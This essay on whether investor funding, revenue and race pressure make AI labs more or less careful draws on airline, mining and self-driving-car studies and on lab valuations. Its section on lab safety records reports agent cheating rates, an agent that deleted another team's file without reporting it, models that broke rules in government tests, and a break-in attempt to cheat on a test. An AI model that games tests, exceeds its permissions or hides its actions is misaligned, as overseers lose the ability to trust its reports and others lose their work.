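*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, distinguishes a "judgment-proof" firm, which has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes, from a firm in financial distress, whose choices are distorted by a tight budget or the need to survive. Investors' money helps with both problems, but the owners still can't lose more than the firm is worth. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion could gain $2 billion by releasing a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing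 $10 trillion of damage. The average loss to the world would be $100 billion, but the owners' average loss would be only $1 billion, so they release the model. Deep funding therefore gives owners a reason to prevent accidents that a large company could pay for, but it does much less to prevent catastrophes.

Cash in the bank makes waiting easier, but a high valuation can make it harder if it depends on beating rivals. In the example from section 2, half of each lab's value depended on beating its rivals, and a month's head start was worth 2.5 percent of the lab's total value. If the tests also set research back by three months, they would cost a $100 billion lab about $7.5 billion, which is more than the accident's average cost of $3 billion.

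### Airlines, factories and mines

Economists have tested the argument in industries that have to report their accidents. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compares the accidents of 35 American airlines in each year from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins (roughly, operating profit as a share of revenue) the year before. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

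Good managers might both earn profits and prevent accidents, which would produce this pattern even if money had no effect. Rose therefore compared each airline with its own long-run average. The link grew stronger, so the same airline tended to have more accidents after less profitable years. But the link came mainly from smaller airlines, where each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 2 to 3 percent fewer accidents. The largest airlines showed no clear link, and from 1981 to 1986 large airlines reported more of the less serious incidents after profitable years. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that government inspectors may watch them more closely.

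A later study had a different result for the airlines in the worst trouble. Brigham Young University reported that Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found they were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. The risk was highest for airlines close to their profit goals. Madsen doubted that anyone consciously traded safety for a target, but a manager who is just short of one can easily postpone maintenance. On this evidence, a lab slightly behind its revenue forecast might be more tempted to cut corners than one close to bankruptcy.

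*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) used a much larger sample of 25,380 American workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets, injuries at its workplaces rose by 5.6 percent the following year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5 percent. Future debt had no link with current injuries, which makes it less likely that accidents were causing the borrowing.

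The researchers then looked for changes in companies' cash that had nothing to do with safety. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. In 2007 and 2008 the financial crisis hurt companies whose loans happened to fall due just as banks stopped lending. Rising oil prices gave oil companies more to spend on their other businesses, although this test covered only 19 firms. All three tests linked more cash to fewer injuries. Together they imply that a typical large increase in cash flow cuts injuries by roughly 8 to 12 percent, and by more at companies with a lot of debt.

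Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher chance of bankruptcy, were also more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Companies with more debt due when the financial crisis began had more recalls too. Product recalls are closer to the worry about AI than workplace injuries are, because an unsafe product harms customers as well as staff.

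Pressure from lenders, like a lack of money, can make a company less safe. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety deteriorates after a company breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors push it to cut costs.

A boom can make firms less careful, the opposite of what the desperation argument predicts. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, 2022) studied American metal mines, whose owners have no control over world prices. When the price of a mine's metal rises, the owner has more money for safety equipment, but every hour spent on training or maintenance also costs more in lost output. A 1 percent price rise led to 0.15 percent more injuries per full-time worker and 0.13 percent more violations of safety rules. Violations that inspectors blamed on negligent or wilful acts also rose.

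Charles and colleagues isolated the effect of money by studying companies that owned mines producing different metals. If the price of copper rises, a company's gold mine may receive some of the extra cash, but its own output is worth no more than before. Injuries at such mines fell, so more cash made mines safer. More valuable output made them more dangerous, and this effect was larger when a mine's own metal rose in price and both effects applied. Investment premised on AGI also combines the two, since it gives labs cash and increases what they lose by finishing late.

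### Which findings apply to AI labs?

The leading labs are quite unlike the companies in these studies. Anthropic, for example, has enough cash to pay for more safety tests without cutting anything else. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when they compared each workplace with itself over time. Their study therefore provides less support for the claim that cash makes firms safer than for the claim that debt makes them less safe.

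Anthropic's compute commitments resemble debt, so if its revenue stalled, it could come under the same pressure as a company with loans coming due. Managers might then see a safety team as expensive, but a bigger danger is that they would release the next model early to bring in customers.

An airline that has a crash also loses a plane and its reputation, and sometimes goes out of business. A factory produces less when its workers are injured. But the harm from a misused AI model may fall almost entirely on people outside the lab. Federal inspectors limited how far the large airlines in Rose's study could let safety slip, and no comparable agency inspects AI labs. So the owners of AI labs probably have less to lose from accidents and face weaker outside checks.

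Madsen's finding about targets may become more relevant as labs go public. Charles and colleagues cite a study by Caskey and Ozel that found pressure to meet earnings expectations raises injury rates. Anthropic's founders can ignore shareholders' votes, but they will still have to publish results every quarter and explain any that disappoint.

### Does falling behind make people careless?

A rich lab can still fall behind its rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, studied how people behave in that position. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired volunteers online to play companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against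 an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player in front at the end won 100 points.

The winner could still lose everything, and the chance of this rose with how often they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

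These rules give players a strong incentive to take a little risk. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player needs only one Unsafe round out of nine to win. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that player has only a 10 percent chance of losing everything and can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 if both play Safe throughout.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting the data, and the predictions failed. Among the 338 participants they analysed, people played Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90 percent as with 60 percent. Their appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. According to one caption in the paper, this group played Unsafe less than the others, but the regressions suggest it played Unsafe more.

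The researchers then searched the data for other patterns, which is weaker evidence because testing many patterns will turn up some by chance. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. A player's odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival played Unsafe as after a rival played Safe.

The effect in the paper's title is much less certain. After a round in which both players had played Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's opening move (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe, perhaps because playing Unsafe had put them ahead.

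Everyone in the experiment started with the same amount of money, so it can't show whether wealth makes people careful. A direct test would give some players a large balance to lose in a setback. If falling behind encourages recklessness, funding one lab could make its rivals less careful. In section 5's example of scarce chips, doubling one lab's budget made the other two about 13 percent slower, which would put both further behind.

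### When cheaper compute makes labs safer

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that must buy their compute. Each lab chooses how much to buy and how to divide it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. Investors who accept a low return affect a lab much as a cut in the price of compute would, so the model can be used to think about cheap capital.

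Suppose all the labs are alike and compute becomes cheaper for everyone. Each will buy more, but a more capable system is usually harder to make safe. The result depends on which effect is stronger. In the model, a lab's odds of avoiding a disaster are:

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ), where p = B × X_p^β

The lab spends X_s units of compute on safety and X_p on performance, and p is its performance. The numbers α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. A and B are constants, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Cheaper compute makes disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if θ is above it.

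If safety and performance both improve with the square root of compute, α and β are 0.5 and the dividing line is θ = 1. Suppose a lab with an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 4 to 1, doubles its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by 19 percent and the chance of a safe outcome becomes about 83 percent. If θ is 1.5, the odds fall by 16 percent and the chance becomes about 77 percent. The lab doubles its safety budget in both cases, so higher safety spending alone doesn't show that a lab has become safer.

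Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. It could be low, or even negative, if customers refuse to buy unsafe systems. Jensen and colleagues think it is more likely that safety and performance conflict, in which case a general fall in the price of compute would be dangerous.

When only one lab gets cheaper compute, the effect on safety depends on the size of the subsidy. If the subsidy is large enough, the other labs can't compete, so the favoured lab can win while spending heavily on safety, and the chance of disaster falls toward zero. But a small subsidy can raise that chance, because it speeds up the lab without securing its lead.

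The model also casts doubt on a common reason for investing in a cautious lab. Helping a lab usually lowers the risk if that lab thinks safety is much harder than its rivals do, but often raises it if the lab is only somewhat more cautious. In the model, Tallinn's investment in Anthropic would probably lower the risk only if Anthropic was much more worried about safety than its competitors, or if the money could give it a decisive lead.

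The labs in this model can't go bankrupt or leave the race, so it doesn't test the claim that poor labs gamble. It does show that a solvent lab with cheap capital can choose to become more dangerous.

### Funding and safety records of AI labs

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* offers a rough test. In July 2026 it graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very powerful AI. Seven experts set the grades, using public documents and a company survey. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and one of the graders, Stuart Russell, blames investors for the race.

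In December the security startup Gray Swan published a different kind of measure, the share of test runs in which an AI agent cheated on an ordinary task. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages each model's rate over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file another team was still using, without reporting it.

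The table lists these results alongside each lab's funding. The numerical grades, on a scale where 4 is an A, come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

| Lab | Money behind it | Safety grade, July 2026 | Cheating rate, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $141 billion raised before its listing | C+ (2.66) | 4.1% (Fable 5.2) |
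| OpenAI | $40 billion in its March 2025 round alone | C (2.28) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's profits | C (2.01) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) and 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Meta | Its own profits | Fourth place | – |
| Z.ai | About $2 billion raised | Fifth or sixth place | Among the highest |
| xAI | $20 billion in its January 2026 round alone | F (0.65) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |
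| DeepSeek | Its founder's fortune until June 2026 | F (0.47) | – |
| Mistral | €1.7 billion in its 2025 round | F (last place) | – |

The grades only partly support the desperation argument. Anthropic and OpenAI, the best-funded independent labs, came top, while DeepSeek and Mistral, which had far less money, failed. But xAI also failed, ranking below Z.ai, which had raised about a tenth of what xAI raised in a single round. Alphabet and Meta came third and fourth, although they could outspend any independent lab.

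Comparing a company with its own past, as Rose does, is more informative. xAI came fourth in the previous index, in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It then raised $20 billion, and Musk merged it with SpaceX. By July it had fallen to seventh. Meta rose from sixth to fourth over the same months, although its wealth had hardly changed.

The richest labs also became less willing to promise caution as their funding grew. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the voluntary safety system eroding before governments have replaced it. A lab with enough cash to survive a long pause can still refuse to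 promise one if it fears falling behind competitors.

Gan notes that in 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to keeping superintelligence under control. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who helped lead that work, resigned and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI had more money than ever, but product teams and safety researchers were competing for the same chips.

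The comparison covers so few labs that one company can change the apparent pattern, and most of them differ in age, country and business as well as funding. Causation could run the other way, because careful labs may attract business customers and therefore investors. A rich company can also hire people to write the safety policies that earn good grades. eWeek cautions that the scores don't certify how safely the models behave in use.

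The cheating rates do measure behaviour, and Faisal reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest. But Google's two results differ by almost 55 percentage points, though the same company paid for both models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and the Chinese startup Moonshot were among the worst. Nvidia is one of the world's richest companies, so a lack of money can't explain its result.

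Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute in July ranked the two leading labs in the opposite order to Gray Swan's. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that three OpenAI models broke the rules in 11.4 to 14.1 percent of runs, against 9.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These were older models doing cybersecurity tasks, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. More capable models didn't cheat more, and the researchers attributed the cheating to training methods, according to CyberScoop.

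Embarrassment may partly explain OpenAI's low rate in December. The Hugging Face break-in was an attempt to cheat on a test, and it gave the company a strong reason to fix the problem before its next release. OpenAI took more care after this public failure while its losses were widening, though it could still count on investors to cover them.

### Three well-funded self-driving car companies

Self-driving cars have a longer safety record than AI agents, and their accidents are easier to count. Uber, Cruise and Waymo all had rich backers, but they weren't equally careful.

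In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. It had also cut the number of safety drivers from two to one, and the remaining driver was watching a video on a phone. The self-driving unit had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

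Uber could easily have paid for a second driver. Two months before the crash, investors led by SoftBank had put $1.25 billion of new money into the company, though it had lost about $4.5 billion the previous year. A year after Herzberg's death, SoftBank's fund, Toyota and the parts maker Denso agreed to invest $1 billion in the self-driving unit. Uber gave up the unit in December 2020.

General Motors, the main owner of the robotaxi company Cruise, spent more than $10 billion on it. In October 2023, another driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of misrepresenting what had happened. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the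 robotaxis in December 2024.

Cruise had been expanding into many cities that year and aimed for $1 billion of revenue in 2025. It had enough money but little time to meet that goal. It resembled the airlines in Madsen's study that were close to their targets, and its owner had set much of Cruise's target.

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public only in 2020. Alphabet paid for nearly all of that work. In 2025 Waymo's researchers reported that, across 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. The company has an interest in that figure, and in December 2025 it recalled its software because the cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses.

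Deep funding probably helped Waymo be careful, since a startup would have struggled to pay engineers for eleven years without a public driverless service. But Uber and Cruise also had money, and both were trying to catch up with Waymo. Their behaviour fits the race models in which a leader can be more cautious than its pursuers. It also fits a simpler explanation, that Alphabet was willing to wait while General Motors and Uber wanted a business by a certain date. Either way, investors' patience and the company's place in the race mattered more than the size of its budget.

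## Is revenue replacing the AGI premium, and would that slow the race?

Alphabet's existing business gave Waymo time to be careful. Anthropic and OpenAI now earn tens of billions of dollars a year from their own customers. If investors value them for that revenue rather than as bets on AGI, the labs may no longer need to convince investors that they will win a race. But customers can also reward speed, and the labs can spend that revenue on the same chips they buy with investors' money.

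### Prices and revenue since 2023

A lab's revenue multiple is its valuation divided by its yearly revenue. When the multiple falls, revenue has grown faster than the valuation, so less of the valuation rests on hopes for the future. The multiple is easy to miscalculate because the labs' revenue grows so fast. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. The multiple is 42 using its run-rate at the end of 2025, about $9 billion, but 20 using the rate for the first quarter of 2026.

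The table therefore pairs each price with revenue from about the same time. Anthropic's private valuations come from Sacra's *Anthropic*. For dates up to February 2026, its revenue is four times the quarterly figure in its prospectus, as reported by Nolan and by Parekh (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*. Most of OpenAI's figures for 2025 come from Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), and its price in March 2026 comes from NiftyTrader, a markets site.

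| Lab | Date | Valuation ($ billion) | Run-rate revenue ($ billion) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2023 | 29 | 0.2 | 145 |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | 300 | 7.5 (estimate) | 40 |
| OpenAI | August 2025 | 500 (under discussion) | 13 | 38 |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | 852 | 24 | 36 |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | 1,250 (current funding round) | 50 | 25 |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | 61.5 | 1.5 | 41 |
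| Anthropic | September 2025 | 183 | 5.6 | 33 |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | 380 | 19 | 20 |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | 965 | 47 | 21 |
| Anthropic | 19 November 2026 | 1,750 | 81 (October) | 22 |
| Anthropic | 4 December 2026 | About 2,200 | 81 (October) | 27 |

The March 2025 estimate assumes that OpenAI's revenue grew steadily from $5 billion at the start of the year to $13 billion in August. The early 2023 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Charted*, and the early 2026 figure from Voronoi (2026). Anthropic's latest two run-rates come from SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO amid rapid growth* and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Its $1.75 trillion valuation, from the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), is as of the end of its first day of trading.

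Both labs' valuations have fallen a long way as multiples of revenue. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $900B Valuation Bid Makes More Sense Now* puts some of Anthropic's earlier private rounds above 90 times revenue. Anthropic's 2023 revenue was only $41 million, so almost everything investors paid for was still to come.

Anthropic's multiple then stopped falling and stayed near 20 from February to its first day of trading in November, because the company's price and revenue both more than quadrupled. The multiple has risen since, although the December figure is a little too high because it uses October's revenue.

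As a rough benchmark, Apple and Alphabet are worth about 11 times their yearly revenue, by the figures in Fortune (2026). At that multiple, Anthropic's revenue would have supported about $210 billion of its price in February and about $890 billion in November. The rest of the price, which pays for any growth beyond an established company's, rose from about $170 billion to $860 billion, or from 45 to 49 percent of the total. Revenue replaced some of investors' hopes in 2025, but in 2026 both have grown.

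At a lab with no revenue, the whole price rests on expectations. Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's startup, was worth $10 billion to $12 billion within months of its founding, according to 42neurons (2025), and had not yet released a product. Even this price isn't a pure bet on AGI, because investors could have expected the lab to build ordinary products, or a richer company to pay for its researchers, as Microsoft did with Inflection. The lab's valuation is also under 1 percent of Anthropic's, so if investors are still paying a large AGI premium, most of it is in the labs that already have customers.

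### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's prospectus gives the best evidence that a frontier lab can fund itself from revenue. Revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Costs grew much more slowly. According to Parekh, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. That rose to 58 cents in the third quarter because it had to buy expensive compute at short notice.

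Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, of which $94.3 billion came from notes it had sold to investors that convert into shares. As the company's valuation rose, the shares it owed them became more valuable, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company. The operating loss, which excludes this increase, was $1.26 billion, and Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, according to Sacra.

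OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts, so its multiple is less reliable. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) notes that companies can base a run-rate on a quarter, a month or even one day, and that OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own. *OpenAI Is Trapped in Growth* (Yuan, 2026, in Chinese) reports that the company's $3 billion advertising run-rate is based on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days of the year.

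### Working a price backwards

We can estimate how much growth investors expect by calculating the revenue that would justify the price. Suppose someone bought Anthropic shares at the end of the first day, when the company was worth $1.75 trillion. They want a return of 12 percent a year, which is the discount rate, and plan to sell after five years. Anthropic pays no dividends in the meantime.

The company must then be worth $1.75 trillion × 1.12⁵, or about $3.08 trillion, in late 2031. Assume that by then it is a mature business and investors pay 28 times its yearly profit, as they did for Microsoft in August 2026, by Fortune's figures. It would need a profit of $110 billion, almost as much as Apple earned last year. If it keeps 30 percent of its revenue as profit, between Apple's margin and Alphabet's, it needs revenue of $367 billion. In general:

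revenue needed = price × (1 + discount rate)^years ÷ (profit margin × profit multiple)

Growing from $81 billion to $367 billion in five years takes 35 percent a year. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Discount rate | Profit margin | Price at sale ÷ profit | Revenue needed in 2031 | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 30% | 28 | $367 billion | 35% |
| 20% | 30% | 28 | $518 billion | 45% |
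| 12% | 30% | 20 | $514 billion | 45% |
| 12% | 15% | 28 | $734 billion | 55% |
| 20% | 15% | 20 | $1,450 billion | 78% |

Anthropic earned a 15 percent margin in the third quarter, on an adjusted basis that leaves out stock-based pay and donations. The calculation also ignores its cash, which would lower the growth needed, and any new shares it issues, which would raise it. Tomasz Tunguz of Theory Ventures did a similar calculation for a price of $2 trillion and got 50 percent growth, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026).

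Even 78 percent a year would be slower than Anthropic's recent growth. Its run-rate grew about ninefold in the ten months to October 2026. In October it rose from $71 billion to $81 billion, and at that monthly growth rate it would pass $367 billion in less than a year. Anthropic expects its growth to slow, perhaps significantly. Its internal projections still put revenue at roughly $200 billion by 2028, according to SentiSense's *Anthropic Reports $11.5B Revenue in Second Quarter*. On the 35 percent path, the run-rate would be only $148 billion in October 2028.

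So to justify the price, Anthropic has to become about as large and profitable as Apple within five years. Investors can believe that without believing in a "country of geniuses". It would be extraordinary for a company founded in 2021, but it is a much smaller claim than the $50 trillion of profits in section 1's example.

### Why the calculation can't isolate AGI

For the same price and accounts, the size of the AGI premium depends on how much growth an analyst considers ordinary. Under the assumptions in the table's top row, an analyst who thinks Anthropic would grow 35 percent a year without AGI finds no premium. If the analyst thinks 20 percent is ordinary, the business is worth $960 billion without AGI and the premium is $790 billion. At 10 percent, the premium is $1.13 trillion.

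The price could also be an average of very different futures. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that Anthropic grows 15 percent a year, which would make it worth about $780 billion today. To justify the price, the company would have to be worth about $10.5 trillion in the remaining 10 percent of cases. An investor with that view is making the kind of bet described in section 1, but pays the same for a share as someone who expects steady growth of 35 percent a year.

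Asking where the growth will come from doesn't settle the matter either. Businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on software, according to an analyst quoted by Fried, so Anthropic could reach $367 billion by taking a quarter of that market. It could also get there by selling AI that does whole jobs. A coding assistant that takes on longer tasks every few months moves gradually from the first kind of product to the second, so there is no particular date when its revenue stops being ordinary software revenue.

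The prospectus mixes revenue with expectations of AGI. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, a forecast of 35 percent growth already assumes part of what people mean by AGI. An investor may think they are paying for software sales when those sales depend on models that AI, rather than human researchers, will design.

AI agents already do some of OpenAI's AI research. Yuan reports that in October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at public prices, 62 percent more than in September, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. Each active researcher was running 1.68 times as many experiments as in the baseline from a year earlier. OpenAI's next product will therefore be partly a result of AI research done by AI, even if customers buy it only for help with spreadsheets.

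Forecasts have underestimated Anthropic's growth. Dubach cites investor presentations that projected revenue of $26 billion in 2026 and $70 billion in 2028. Anthropic's 2026 revenue passed $26 billion before the end of September, and its October run-rate was above $70 billion. Epoch AI warned early in 2026 that extrapolating recent trends was aggressive because growth this fast usually slows, but Anthropic's trend held for another half year. An investor who relied on cautious forecasts would have seen a huge AGI premium in Anthropic's February price, but by November sales alone would have accounted for most of that premium.

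### Where the revenue looks fragile

Since the summer, investors have had reasons to doubt that sales can support these prices. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to Anthropic's models being weaker for a time relative to OpenAI's, and mentions claims that customers use less AI in summer. He expected growth to pick up again, and October's figures support him.

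Price cuts also reduced revenue. Anthropic estimated that cheaper new models and contractual discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52 percent, so the cuts account for only a small part of the slowdown.

Some of the pressure comes from Chinese labs whose models anyone can download and run. Sacra reports that Cursor, a coding-tool company of the kind labs want as a customer, built its Composer 2.5 model on one from Moonshot. American computing companies offer Moonshot's larger Kimi K3, released in July 2026, without sending any data to China. Competition between the leading labs has also cut prices. Yuan reports that Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at a fifth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 nearly matched the company's best model at 40 percent of the price.

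OpenAI's trouble is more serious. Its revenue run-rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below its internal plan. News reports in late September had put it at $70 billion, based on information for investors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. OpenAI raised its 2026 revenue forecast by about $5 billion, but it also raised its forecast of cash use by $20 billion, to $45 billion. Its latest quarterly operating loss, $13.5 billion, was larger than Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

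Investors reacted to the weak demand for OpenAI's shares as they would with any other company. In September OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It cut those targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion, and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November. Forlini suggests that slowing revenue growth could be one reason.

If investors were mainly buying a small chance of an enormous payoff from AGI, a few months of flat sales shouldn't matter much to them, so their reluctance is some evidence that revenue now drives prices. But OpenAI's sales stalled because customers preferred other models. That also suggests the company is less likely to build AGI first, so an investor who cared only about AGI would have paid less too.

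### How revenue could free a lab

A lab funded by investors has to raise money again every year or so, which is much easier after releasing a model that beats its rivals and harder during a long pause. Revenue could remove this pressure. Amodei seemed to want that when he told Fortune in December 2025 that he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center". He also thought Anthropic's revenue might well pass OpenAI's within a year, and it did.

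If investors had withdrawn in 2025, Anthropic would have lost more than half of its budget. In the third quarter of 2026 it would have lost almost nothing, because its operations brought in more cash than they used. It would still need investors' money if growth stalled and its compute commitments came due, but it could keep up its present pace without another funding round.

OpenAI, by contrast, expects to use another $40 billion of cash in 2027 even if its revenue triples to $105 billion. Forlini's source says OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for about three years at that rate. But it plans to list its shares in 2027 and will have to explain its prospects to investors well before the money runs out.

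Earning a profit could also give managers the freedom to be careful. Anthropic's founders control most shareholder votes, and because the company is a public benefit corporation, they can give up some profit for other goals. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. A board that didn't need to raise money could use that duty to justify a delay.

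There is little evidence yet that revenue has slowed either lab. Anthropic delayed its next model for at least six weeks when its sales were growing quickly, but OpenAI also held back its largest training run in August while its losses were widening. Both could afford a short delay, so only a long one would show whether a profitable lab is more willing to wait.

### How revenue could pay for the race

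Revenue that frees a lab from investors also lets it keep racing. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. If serving customers took up no more than 27 percent of that, as Gan found at one frontier lab, at least $7.2 billion went to research and other uses in three months, compared with $4.1 billion for research compute in all of 2025. Customers covered nearly all of the third-quarter sum, whereas investors had to cover much of the 2025 sum.

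Yuan reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at an Axios event on 3 December that the company earns revenue to fund AI development. That is a reasonable plan given OpenAI's mission, but it means that extra revenue pays for more research instead of leading the company to slow down.

A collapse in enthusiasm for AGI would therefore slow Anthropic much less now than in 2024, when its revenue was $386 million. Revenue growth also makes it harder to slow frontier AI development by discouraging investors. By the time governments or campaigners persuaded investors to stop funding the leading labs, the labs with the most customers might no longer need their money.

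### Customers who follow the best model

Customers, like investors, can push a lab to hurry if they leave whenever a rival releases something better. Spending in autumn 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between labs' models, offers some evidence that they do. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 23.9 percent of estimated spending there soon after its release. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only 19 days after Astra, and by its fourth week Opus 5.5 had 33.4 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra had 5.9 percent the same number of days after its own release.

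Total revenue followed a similar pattern. OpenAI's grew by about half in the third quarter, when Anthropic's models were struggling, and stalled in the next two months as Anthropic pulled ahead. Yuan reports that OpenAI wrote on 30 November that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to do safety research, and that this had hurt it competitively. The pause may have contributed to the stall, although early testers disliked GPT-6.2 for reasons unrelated to safety, such as how hard it was to work with.

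Customers in general switch models less easily than OpenRouter's users, who choose it because it lets them compare models. Large businesses connect a model to their files and software and train their staff to use it, which makes switching harder. Anthropic's prospectus shows that customers from a year earlier now spend, as a group, about nine times as much as they did then, though they had plenty of chances to leave during the summer.

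In Gan's model, whether customers are loyal matters more than the difference between revenue and hopes of AGI. Revenue from customers who would switch to the winner should count as part of the prize, although Section 2 treated the ordinary business as something a lab keeps even if it loses the race.

Suppose three equal labs are valued entirely on their revenue, with no AGI premium. If 20 percent of each lab's value comes from customers who would leave for a better model, a lab will accept a month of delay only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by at least about 3.8 percentage points. If 80 percent does, the delay must cut the risk by about 12.8 points, compared with 8.3 in Gan's baseline, where half of each lab's value depends on winning. So labs could race harder than before even if every investor saw them as ordinary businesses.

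The comparison probably overstates the pressure from customers. Gan's prize goes permanently to one lab, whereas Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them with each release. A lab that falls behind can win the work back with its next model, so it loses a few months of sales, which is much less than losing AGI. Lower prices could also weaken the pressure, because a lead is worth less if rivals can sell something similar a few weeks later.

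Cheap models can also have the opposite effect. A lab can charge high prices only for what its competitors can't yet do, and Fried notes that investors in Anthropic are betting on models good enough to justify premium prices. When a free Chinese model matches last year's best model, the older model brings in less revenue. A lab that stopped improving would lose sales even if no American rival overtook it.

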